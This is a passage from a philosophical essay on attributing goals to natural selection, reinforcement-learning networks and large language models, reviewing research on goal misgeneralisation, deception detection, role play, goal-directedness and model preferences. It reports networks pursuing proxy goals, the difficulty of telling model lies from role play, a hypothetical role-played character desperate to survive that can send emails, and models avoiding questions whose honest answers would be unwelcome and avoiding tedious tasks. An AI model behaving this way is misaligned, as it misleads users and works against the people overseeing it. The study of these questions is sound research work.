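The polar bear is also a poor example of two traits that are rival explanations for selection, because white fur helps the bear *by* matching the snow. Whiteness and matching sometimes occur separately, as when snow comes late and snowshoe hares in their white winter coats are left on brown ground. Marketa Zimova, Scott Mills and Joshua Nowak tracked wild hares in Montana and reported in 2016 that a mismatched coat lowered their weekly survival by up to 7%. White fur is a disadvantage without snow, so when selection favours it in winter, it does so because the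 fur matches the snow.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini make a better point when they argue that adaptations as a whole have little in common. More than 10,000 species are said to share Central Park in New York, and no single formula predicts which traits will help each of them. Sober thinks biologists' useful theories are at a middle level of generality, with separate theories of the sex ratio, foraging and cooperation.

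Dennett could reject the second step too. In the essay on the coin machine, he had written that selection can "choose" a design for one reason rather than another without representing either the choice or the reasons. He could therefore agree that selection is mindless and still talk about Mother Nature's reasons. Leiter Reports (2007) reproduces part of a letter in which Dennett attributed Fodor's hostility to the mistaken belief that a science of the mind would leave no room for values. Fodor answered that he found it increasingly hard to tell Dennett's arguments from his rhetoric. He had some reason to complain here, since his motives don't affect whether his argument works.

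### Is selection itself an agent?

If selection for a trait requires only causes, biologists can explain adaptations without Mother Nature, but she might still be a useful fiction. Okasha defends treating organisms as agents but thinks biologists should stop treating selection as one, because selection has no foresight and need not raise fitness.

The giraffe's laryngeal nerve illustrates natural selection's lack of foresight. The nerve connects organs only a few inches apart, but it runs from the head down to the heart, loops round the aorta and comes back up, which adds about fifteen feet of unnecessary nerve. An engineer would have rerouted it, but selection can only favour variants that already exist and do better, and apparently no giraffe with a usable short cut ever appeared.

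Dennett accepted in 1993 that selection has no foresight and does not guarantee the best result. But he thought it differed from engineers only in degree, because some dull engineers stick to their habits and use a good solution only if it occurs to them. Such engineers exist, but even they can reject a bad design before building it, whereas selection can reject one only after some animal has lived with it.

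The second reason is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose that a short tree among short neighbours has a fitness of 1, while a tall tree among short neighbours gets more light and has a fitness of 1.2. Among tall neighbours, a tall tree has a fitness of 0.8, because its expensive trunk no longer gains it any extra light, and a short tree in their shade has 0.5. If tall trees make up a proportion *q* of the forest and the trees are randomly mixed, the average fitnesses are

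tall: 1.2 − 0.4*q*; short: 1 − 0.5*q*.

The tall trees do better at every value of *q*, so they take over. As they do, the mean fitness of the forest falls from 1 to 0.8. Selection has favoured the fitter type in every generation and left all the trees worse off. (Where heterozygotes are the fittest, selection fails in a different way, by stopping short of the best possible population.)

One could reply that selection only wants trees that outdo their neighbours, not a flourishing forest. Von Bülow considers roughly this goal the most plausible. He limits it to a single population, because an agent in charge of all life would be helping both predators to catch their prey and the prey to escape. He then asks what beliefs Mother Nature would need. She might "believe" that good eyesight aids survival in one population, but that eyes waste resources in a population living in dark caves.

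Beliefs are useful in explanations largely because they can be false. A chess player may lose a queen because he wrongly thought the square was safe. Mother Nature's beliefs could be false only through accidents, for example if lightning kept striking the animals with the best eyesight. Von Bülow thinks that over many animals and many generations such accidents almost never decide the outcome. A biologist will therefore always say that a trait spread because it was better, and never because Mother Nature wrongly thought it was. The facts about what helps reproduction explain the spread without any mention of beliefs.

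He overstates how reliable selection is, because slightly harmful alleles quite often become universal by chance in small populations. A biologist needs the population size and the size of the harm to estimate how often this happens, and it doesn't help to add that Mother Nature misjudged the allele.

The frog's snap at a pellet can be explained without attributing a false belief to natural selection. Selection shaped the frog's eye in ponds where almost all small, dark, moving things were food, and it was not responding to pellets. One could say that selection falsely "believed" such things to be food, but "frogs evolved where moving dots were food" explains the snap just as briefly.

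Von Bülow proposes replacing Mother Nature with a "selection stance", which assumes only that a process keeps filtering varied things for some quality. He suggests it would also fit the immune system, learning by reward and programs that computers improve by selection. The training of neural networks resembles these processes. To understand the broken-wing trick, a biologist still has to consider what the predator wants and what it takes the bird to be, but this applies the intentional stance to the predator, not to selection. Millikan similarly thinks that biologists would miss important patterns if they stopped talking about functions, but would lose nothing by dropping talk of nature's beliefs.

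The case for calling selection an agent is therefore weaker than the case for the honeybee worker or the driving X chromosome. Attributing goals to the worker and the chromosome gave biologists a reason to look for policing and for suppressors. "Selection wants successful reproducers" leads them to expect only that traits which help reproduction will tend to spread, and they can say that just as briefly without mentioning a goal.

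Dennett can answer that adaptation is a real pattern, which people find faster by asking what a designer would have done. But the pattern he has in mind is in eyes, wings and broken-wing displays, and asking that question tells a biologist what those things are good for. The bee and the chromosome, unlike selection, can also lose. A worker loses when another worker eats her egg, and the X loses when a suppressor spreads, but selection favours whichever side leaves more copies.

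## A game-playing network that misses the coin

Biologists can't go back and raise the ancestors of frogs among inedible pellets to see what their eyes would then be for. Computer scientists can run a similar experiment on a neural network, because they choose the surroundings it learns in and can change them afterwards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to collect a coin in a video game called CoinRun. When the researchers moved the coin, the networks mostly ran past it.

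A neural network of this kind is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the picture on the screen and outputs a probability for each possible move. The weights start out random, so the network plays randomly at first. The training program records the network's moves and any reward (here, points). A second output of the network, called the critic, estimates from each picture how much reward is still to come. If a move turns out better than the critic estimated, the program adjusts the weights slightly to make that move more likely in that situation, and if it turns out worse, to make it less likely. The CoinRun networks trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, and after that their weights stayed fixed.

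### Running right

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Only reaching the coin earns points, and it earns 10. In the levels used to train the network, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then put it in random reachable places. The network still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network kept its skill in the new levels but used it for something other than reaching the coin.

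A character that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often a player that couldn't see the coin would collect it. The trained network collected it slightly more often. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that a network trained in the standard way beat the study's baseline by only 3.63%, and suggests that the network may simply have been better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

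The network's behaviour fits the goal of reaching the right-hand end, but it also fits the goal of reaching the wall there. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the character reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the critic gave its highest estimates when the character was just in front of the wall, and in 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to those estimates. So two parts of the same network had learned different things, and neither had learned to value the coin. The critic is a doubtful place to look for the network's desires, because it plays no part in choosing moves once training is over.

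### Reward compared with fitness

Training partly resembles natural selection. Changes to the weights last if they are associated with higher reward, much as alleles spread if they are associated with more offspring. In the training levels, running right, reaching the wall and getting the coin all led to the same reward, just as snapping at flies, at food and at small moving dots had all fed the frog's ancestors. A process that responds only to results can't favour one of these over another while the results are the same. So the total reward doesn't determine which goal the network ends up with, nor does past fitness determine which goal the frog has.

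Something else must have favoured running right. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn whichever substitute for the reward is easier to learn, perhaps because it is simpler or comes up more often during play. They compare this with evolution, noting that people care more about food and love than about maximising the number of their descendants. In another of their games, the network had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Occasionally it even tried to reach the pictures of collected keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen.

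By Millikan's standard, running right has a definite function, which is to get coins, because it earned a reward only by leading to the coin. The case is clearer than the frog's because the programmers wrote the rule for the reward. But this is the function of a behaviour, and using it to predict what the network will do fails when the coin moves. That prediction requires knowing what the network is heading for now.

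Training also differs from natural selection in several ways. Selection preserves some of many variants, and mutations arise whether or not they are useful. The training program adjusts a single network, calculating for each weight which direction of change would have helped. The network doesn't reproduce, so it has nothing like a driving X chromosome or a worker bee's divided interests. In these respects training is more like a rat learning to press a lever than like the evolution of rats, although the rat starts with hunger and tastes, and the network starts with random weights.

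Even the comparison with the rat is imperfect. The devaluation tests worked because a rat could learn in one place that a food was nasty and act on this later at the lever. The CoinRun network has fixed weights and no memory of earlier pictures, so it can't be taught elsewhere that coins or the right-hand ends of levels have lost their value.

On the other hand, experimenters can change one thing and train the network again. Langosco and colleagues found that networks became much better at pursuing a moved coin if just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for a network to find coins anywhere. So how determinate the goal is depends on how varied the training was.

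*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare cases may still fail to correct a wrong goal. Suppose that one training level in a hundred has its coin somewhere unusual. A network that always runs right may get no reward on that level, but this lowers its average reward by at most 1%, so training for a high average does little to discourage it. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward obtained, and a training program can be made to seek out the levels where regret is largest. The paper proves that roughly maximising the average reward can leave a network with the wrong goal, while roughly minimising the largest regret cannot. In simple grid games, existing methods based on regret did better than the standard one, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret. Natural selection cannot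 correct wrong goals in this way, because it gives little weight to situations that ancestors rarely met.

### Predicting a goal from the training history

Even if the reward does not determine a network's goal, the whole history of its training may largely do so. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 networks to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned to pursue one object, such as a red cross, and others learned to pursue one object and then another. Brown and Young then gave each network a choice between two objects, testing all 276 pairs of 24 objects in 100 mazes per pair. Training had not rewarded choosing one object over the other in these pairs.

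The choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Since 24 scores can replace 276 separate frequencies, the preferences count as a real pattern by Dennett's test.

To predict the scores from the training, they assumed that training adds value to an object's features until the whole object is worth a fixed amount, say 1. If colour and shape count equally, red and cross will each be worth ½ to a network trained on red crosses. If the network then trains on black crosses, the cross already supplies ½, so training adds only another ½, split equally between black and cross. Black is now worth ¼, cross is worth ¾, and red is still worth ½. The network should therefore prefer red crosses, worth 1¼, to the black crosses it was trained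 on last, worth 1.

In the real networks, shape generally had more influence than colour, and black had the least. But goals from the first stage persisted, and a feature that appeared in both stages made it harder for the networks to learn new ones. The model, which has 57 adjustable numbers, fitted 298 networks well, and a version fitted only to networks with one stage of training also predicted those with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order usually matters less than my example of the crosses suggests. Brown and Young trained each network only once and used a single type of network in a single kind of maze.

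These results favour Millikan's view that a definite history can be more useful than observers of the finished product might suppose. But Brown and Young use the history to predict what a network will pursue, whereas Millikan uses it to determine which of an animal's responses are mistakes.

### Agents, devices and a mouse that likes cheese

An instrumentalist can leave the history aside and ask how well a goal predicts the behaviour. Computer scientists have measured this in two ways. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) considers a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four balloons. A "device" reacts by looking up each move in a table, which has one entry for each combination of what is in front of it and which way it last moved. With 24 combinations and four possible moves, there are about 10¹⁴ such tables. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by a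 shortest route, with some errors.

Let *D* be the average probability of the observed moves over all the devices, and *A* their average probability over all the agents. If the two kinds of description are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

The table shows the negative natural logarithms of *D* and *A* for five paths. A lower number means a better prediction.

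| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 92% |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference is about 6.9, which makes "agent" over 900 times as likely as "device". In the units used for Dennett's frames, the goal saves about ten bits. This test compares the goal with a rival description that mentions no goal, which Dennett's own test does not do. "Turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the path of the wall-following triangle far better than any of the four goals does, even though one could say that the triangle wants to avoid the walls.

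The test does not require an agent to plan. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. Describing its reactions would take an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description.

Langosco and colleagues used the test to define goal misgeneralisation, and tried it on paths they built to imitate different kinds of failure. The test gave a 99.99% probability of being an agent to a path-finder that kept going to the goal's old location. It gave under 7% to one that knew a single fixed route and otherwise wandered at random. For CoinRun, the result would depend on which devices the test includes, because "keep right and jump over whatever is in the way" is a short description that mentions no goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, and call their probability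 subjective.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the goal with pure chance instead. They take a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each outcome, and ask how well "it optimises *U*" predicts a system's choices. Since the system may not be very good at optimising *U*, they allow for every level of skill. For each level, they use the most random behaviour that achieves that much utility on average, so that the prediction assumes nothing except the goal and the skill. For a single choice among *n* options, their measure is

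MEG(*U*) = max over *q* of the average of [log₂ *q*(choice) − log₂(1/*n*)].

Here *q* is the probability that the prediction gives to the choice the system actually makes, and the maximum picks the level of skill that predicts best. (MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a series of choices, one adds up the terms.)

Suppose that a mouse finds cheese on its left or its right and heads for it 90% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.9 to its going towards the cheese, while chance gives 0.5. The measure is then

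0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531,

or about 0.53 bits per choice. A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores one bit, and a mouse that chooses at random scores zero. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. Dennett's lectern scores zero for its supposed desire to stay where it is, since it has only one option and there is nothing to predict.

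The measure is worse at identifying which goal a system has. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one, if we consider every possible utility function for each. In the CoinRun training levels, the character could get the coin only by reaching the right-hand end, so its behaviour there could not show that it was pursuing the coin rather than the place. The network can score higher for the coin than for the right-hand end only on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

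They found a related effect in a small grid game. As they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, the best players' scores for that goal fell, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence of trying. But the scores for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the players went to the nearest squares in the area and so looked as if they wanted only those squares.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on which outcomes one considers. For example, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing its own actions. They also suggest that looking inside a network might eventually be a more reliable way to identify its goals than watching its behaviour.

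### Editing the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand part of the maze. When it was later placed elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right-hand corner. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes separated, predicted its choice in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

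Mini and colleagues then looked at the network's activations, the numbers it calculates for each picture. About halfway through the calculation, 32,768 activations are arranged in 128 grids, each corresponding roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these 11 grids with ones from another maze. The network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation could send the network to the corresponding part of the maze, even when the cheese was somewhere else.

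This meets much of Fodor's demand, since an inner state stands for something outside and helps cause the behaviour. But the state Mini and colleagues edited is more like a belief about where the cheese is than a desire for it. The edit works rather like a pellet thrown past a frog, because it makes the network respond as if there were cheese where there is none. Some other part of the calculation must make the network approach the cheese in one maze and ignore it in another. They also found that moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than their edits did, so they had not identified every part of the network that tracks the cheese.

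More recent work has found states that carry information about a network's later actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. They used probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, the probes could predict whether the network would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Probes given only the board did much worse.

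Put together, the predictions usually traced connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers saw the network extend a path forward from a box and backward from a target, or drop a short route that was blocked and build a longer one. They could steer what the network did by altering these plans inside it. No one has found anything comparable in *E. coli*, whose methyl groups record only the past. The evidence from the network is also stronger than the recordings from mice, because Bush and colleagues changed the network's states as well as reading them.

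Reading a goal from a network does not by itself show that the network has that goal. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network trained to predict the recorded behaviour of agents with hidden sub-goals. Probes could identify the current sub-goal about 30% of the time early in the calculation and about 50% from the middle onwards. But these sub-goals belonged to the recorded agents, and the network may have represented them without having them itself. Changing a network's internal state and observing the effect gives better evidence. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) did this with a language model in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They moved the encoding of a programming step into a different programming language, where it triggered the same operation.

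*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a way to detect goal-directedness without first naming a goal. It measures how much more likely a system's behaviour would be if the system had been optimised for a randomly chosen reward than if the behaviour itself had been chosen at random. A stricter version uses rewards available in only a few situations, since these should favour systems that look further ahead. In small artificial environments, a simple classifier could partly tell optimised from random behaviour. The most useful clue was whether the system stayed where it was, which optimised systems did less often.

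They then trained copies of a language model on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every word or word fragment and others feedback on only one or ten of them. A classifier that read the activations could correctly order the copies by how much feedback they had received, even on a different set of problems. This result is interesting, but it is far from detecting a goal. Someone who could tell from a rat's brain whether it had earned a pellet for every lever press or only for some would know how it was trained, but not what it wanted. Similarly, the CoinRun network received a reward at most once per level, but that doesn't show whether it was pursuing the coin or the right-hand end.

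### The case against objective measurement

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching a system's behaviour or by looking inside it. Several of their arguments concern MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is just as "optimal" as one that wants cheese. If there is a black hole instead, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random behaviour again looks the same as optimal behaviour.

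The measure gives zero in the case without cheese, because the mouse can't affect whether it gets any. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but they are equal in that none of them provides evidence of goal-directedness. The measure also gives zero in the black hole case if the only outcome that matters is whether the mouse ends up in the hole. If the time taken also matters, a mouse that hurries towards it may score above zero. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score depends on how one sets up the model, as MacDermott and colleagues had already said.

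The missing cheese does point to a gap in measures based on results. They miss that a mouse may be searching hard for cheese that isn't there, just as a salmon may swim for a stream that has dried up. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to fill this gap by combining behaviour with evidence from inside the agent. It reads the agent's internal map of a grid and judges its moves against both that map and the real grid.

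Their argument about how finely to specify a goal applies much more widely. A mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or just to secure it. We can always add another condition to a goal's description, and no finite set of observations will rule out every addition. But experimenters can often settle the differences that matter for a prediction. A test with a permeable wall showed that the CoinRun network was not heading for the wall, and the rats' choices showed which food they were working for. Dennett could accept that nothing settles the finer details, but it doesn't follow that nothing settles the coarser ones, just as one coastline can be longer than another even if neither has an exact length.

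Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the cheese. What each should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. This seriously limits the practical use of measures that require finding the best course of action. But a quantity, such as the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, can be objective even if nobody can calculate it.

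They object to looking for goals inside the system because different systems may pursue the same goal by different means, and a goal may lie partly outside the system. Their example is a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. Langosco and colleagues had trained a network that behaved similarly. They trained it to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. An observer who said that the network wanted lines would have been describing what the training rewarded, and one simple test was enough to show that the network pursued something else.

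Rajcic and Søgaard's own experiment used up to 1,000 small networks, each of which had learned one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points from two clouds that a straight boundary could separate, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between tasks. The researchers then trained probes to identify which task a network had learned from its weights. Both simple and more complex probes did no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that goals are not directly encoded.

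This is a poor test of that conclusion. A network that sorts points does not pursue anything. Unlike the maze network, it can't reach a result by another route when something blocks the first. The tasks may also have been too similar. If one boundary happened to work for both, the networks would have had nothing different to encode.

Raw weights are also hard to probe. A layer of ten interchangeable units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network does, but a probe that reads the weights as a list receives a different list for each order. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes methods that treat such equivalent lists as the same. Mini and colleagues and Bush and colleagues largely avoided the problem by studying the activations of one network at a time.

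Other researchers have had more success even with raw weights. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, used thousands of networks that had learned to imitate one of five simple machines. One classifier identified the right machine from the weights every time, and another did so 99% of the time. With 100 machines that were more complicated, the best classifier was right 46% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, trained 16,000 networks and found that even a small part of a network's weights can reveal a good deal about how it was trained. These results show that failing with one set of probes is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. They do not show that goals can be read from weights, because none of these networks had goals in any interesting sense either.

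Rajcic and Søgaard's broadest claim is that a measure shows only how a system fits the framework chosen to describe it. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet two people who use the same frame will agree on it. Likewise, anyone who accepts the mouse's options and the utility function will get 0.53 bits. This is close to Dennett's position that people choose whether to take up the intentional stance, but not how well it works. The claim is a stronger objection to treating the score as proof of an inner desire. Rajcic and Søgaard want researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where those assumptions hold, but they do not call the measures fundamentally misguided.

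They recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations, without assuming that the systems have goals. Langosco and colleagues did much the same when they moved the coin. But they made the wall permeable only because they were comparing two possible goals, and it is hard to see why anyone would otherwise have thought of that test.

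## Goals and beliefs in large language models

People who write software with a large language model soon start explaining its mistakes by what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a programmer who decides that Google's model Gemini is confused because it thinks the project uses one software tool when it uses another. The programmer names the right tool in the next request, and this often works. The intentional stance saves a lot of effort here, because tracing the mistake through billions of weights would be hopeless.

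A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge collection of writing. They then adjust it with examples and rewards until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Unlike the network that ran past the coin, it can talk about its own beliefs and wishes. So far, this ability has mostly given researchers more to explain rather than making those beliefs and wishes easier to find.

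### Two unknowns instead of one

Smith and colleagues ask how to test a tool for detecting deception by AI systems. Researchers would need examples in which a model has clearly tried to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. They argue that nobody has good examples yet, because it is so hard to establish what a model believes and wants.

Someone who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often work out the third. If a dog walks past an unguarded sausage, it probably hasn't noticed it, because dogs want sausages. Observers can safely assume that most animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate. Nobody knows which drives to assume in a language model, or whether it has any, so an observer who has seen only its actions has to guess both its beliefs and its desires.

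One candidate for a language model's goal is whatever reduces its errors in training. Smith and colleagues compare this with saying that animals want inclusive fitness, which isn't something animals think about. The comparison may even overstate how unified the model's goals are. Biologists who assume unity of purpose in a worker bee can point out that selection shaped nearly all her traits by one standard. Developers train a language model to predict text, then to give answers that people rate highly, and often then to solve problems in mathematics or programming, and these kinds of training need not produce a single purpose.

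A medical decision shows how much the second unknown matters. Suppose a model declares a patient ill. Let *p* be the probability of illness that it believes in, *m* the cost it puts on missing an illness, and *f* the cost it puts on a false alarm. Declaring the patient ill costs (1 − *p*)*f* on average and declaring the patient healthy costs *pm*, so it makes sense to declare illness if

*pm* > (1 − *p*)*f*.

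The model's decision fits two descriptions of its beliefs and goals. If it assigns a 20% probability to illness, the decision implies that it gives a missed illness more than four times the weight of a false alarm. If it assigns 50%, it need only give a missed illness slightly more weight than a false alarm.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs from desires by asking models for a probability and, separately, for a decision. They used four diagnostic problems in which a model could decline to decide, and looked for the utilities that best explained its decisions. The decisions implied by the stated probabilities and fitted utilities matched between 61% and 82% of the actual decisions, depending on the model. So the models behaved to a fair extent as if they had stable beliefs and desires.

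The models' beliefs and costs did not stay separate when Yamin and colleagues supplied the true probabilities. This should have changed only the beliefs, but the costs implied by the models' decisions also changed, and the models became more willing to commit to a diagnosis. A forecast that held the costs fixed failed to predict how much the true probabilities would help (the correlation was −0.26), but the correlation rose to 0.75 when the forecast let the costs change. "Desires" inferred from one set of conversations would therefore have been wrong for another set that differed only in stating the true probability.

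### Playing a part

In one test that Smith and colleagues discuss, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and also described its own rigid posture and calm face, as a novelist would. It is hard to say whether this was a lie or fiction.

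The researchers found some evidence that Gemini was role-playing. It considered most instructions of this kind much less plausible than ones that real users had written, and telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. But when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise, and they suspect that the instruction had changed what it believed about itself. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A model's false statement may therefore be a lie, part of a role-play or an honest mistake.

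The computer scientist Murray Shanahan thinks role play is the best way to understand large language models in general. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model answers the questions and finally names an object that fits its answers, but if the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, apparently because it had never settled on one. They conclude that the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and that beliefs and desires are best attributed to those characters.

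The game is good evidence that a model can give a confident answer without already holding the belief it seems to express. It is weaker evidence about models that write private notes before they answer, since such a model could write down its object at the start. Shanahan and his colleagues did not find role play reassuring, because a model that plays a character desperate to survive, and that can send emails, may do as much harm as something that really wants to survive. Predicting the harm depends mainly on knowing what would make the performance stop. A single sentence ended the secret agent's performance, while Gemini's belief that it was Qwen was much harder to change.

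Fluent conversation also affects the observer. Many users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, felt that it understood them. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that better conversation might only strengthen the illusion. They are right that a lasting impression can still be false, so tests in which a model has to do something are better evidence.

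### How hard models try

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal and measured how much of their ability the models used to pursue it. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, which showed how well it could measure when that was its only task.

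Their score compares the model's actual result with two others:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of ability − random).

Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model could reach 17 cm with its measuring skill but averages 16.5 cm, it gains 1.5 of a possible 2 cm over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its skill allows.

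Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025. On this task and on a longer one that included it, none clearly used its full ability, although two came close. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step towards something else. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one once. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them.

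Those models are long out of date, so the scores are little evidence about current ones. The score also covers only the goal the experimenters set, which would remain a problem with newer models. A model that measures each block once may have only a weak goal of building the tower, or it may be pursuing brevity, which developers sometimes reward. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the model to an animal that saves energy while it pursues something else. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the model prefers when nobody has given it a goal.

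### Choices that fit a scale of value

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Their list of 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and fitted these numbers so that the probability of preferring *x* to *y* was

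P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)],

where Φ turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. For example, if two outcomes differ in value by 1 and each has a spread of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

Such a scale fits badly if preferences are circular, with *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Choices made by tossing a coin would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three. In the largest models, this happened less than 1% of the time. These models also named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. There is clearly a pattern by Dennett's test, since 1,000 fitted numbers capture much of the information in a list of 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have acquired value systems, some of them disturbing.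 For example, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the question had produced this last result. When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale had a midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair. In another experiment, reversing the order of the possible answers to survey questions, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

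The forced choices still form a pattern, but it may hold only when the model is forced to choose. Someone with no preference between red and blue who always says "red" when pressed will look perfectly consistent. Alternatively, developers may have trained GPT-4o to give the acceptable answer whenever one is offered, and a hidden preference could still affect what it does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues had warned that a model may deny such preferences if asked outright. Asking more questions of the same kind won't settle which explanation is right.

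In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. For answers of the same length, the models chose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as putting words in alphabetical order, more often than the shorter version of a creative one, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference. The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

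Nearly all the models liked "leisure" questions best. The researchers made these questions by letting models write freely, then working backwards to questions that would produce similar text. An equally short explanation is that models choose the questions whose answers they are most likely to write anyway, which doesn't require a love of leisure. It is harder to explain the dislike of tedious work this way. Wang and colleagues argue that the choices are sincere because they have consequences for the models. This argument is only partly convincing, since having to sort 160 words is unwelcome only to something that already minds sorting words.

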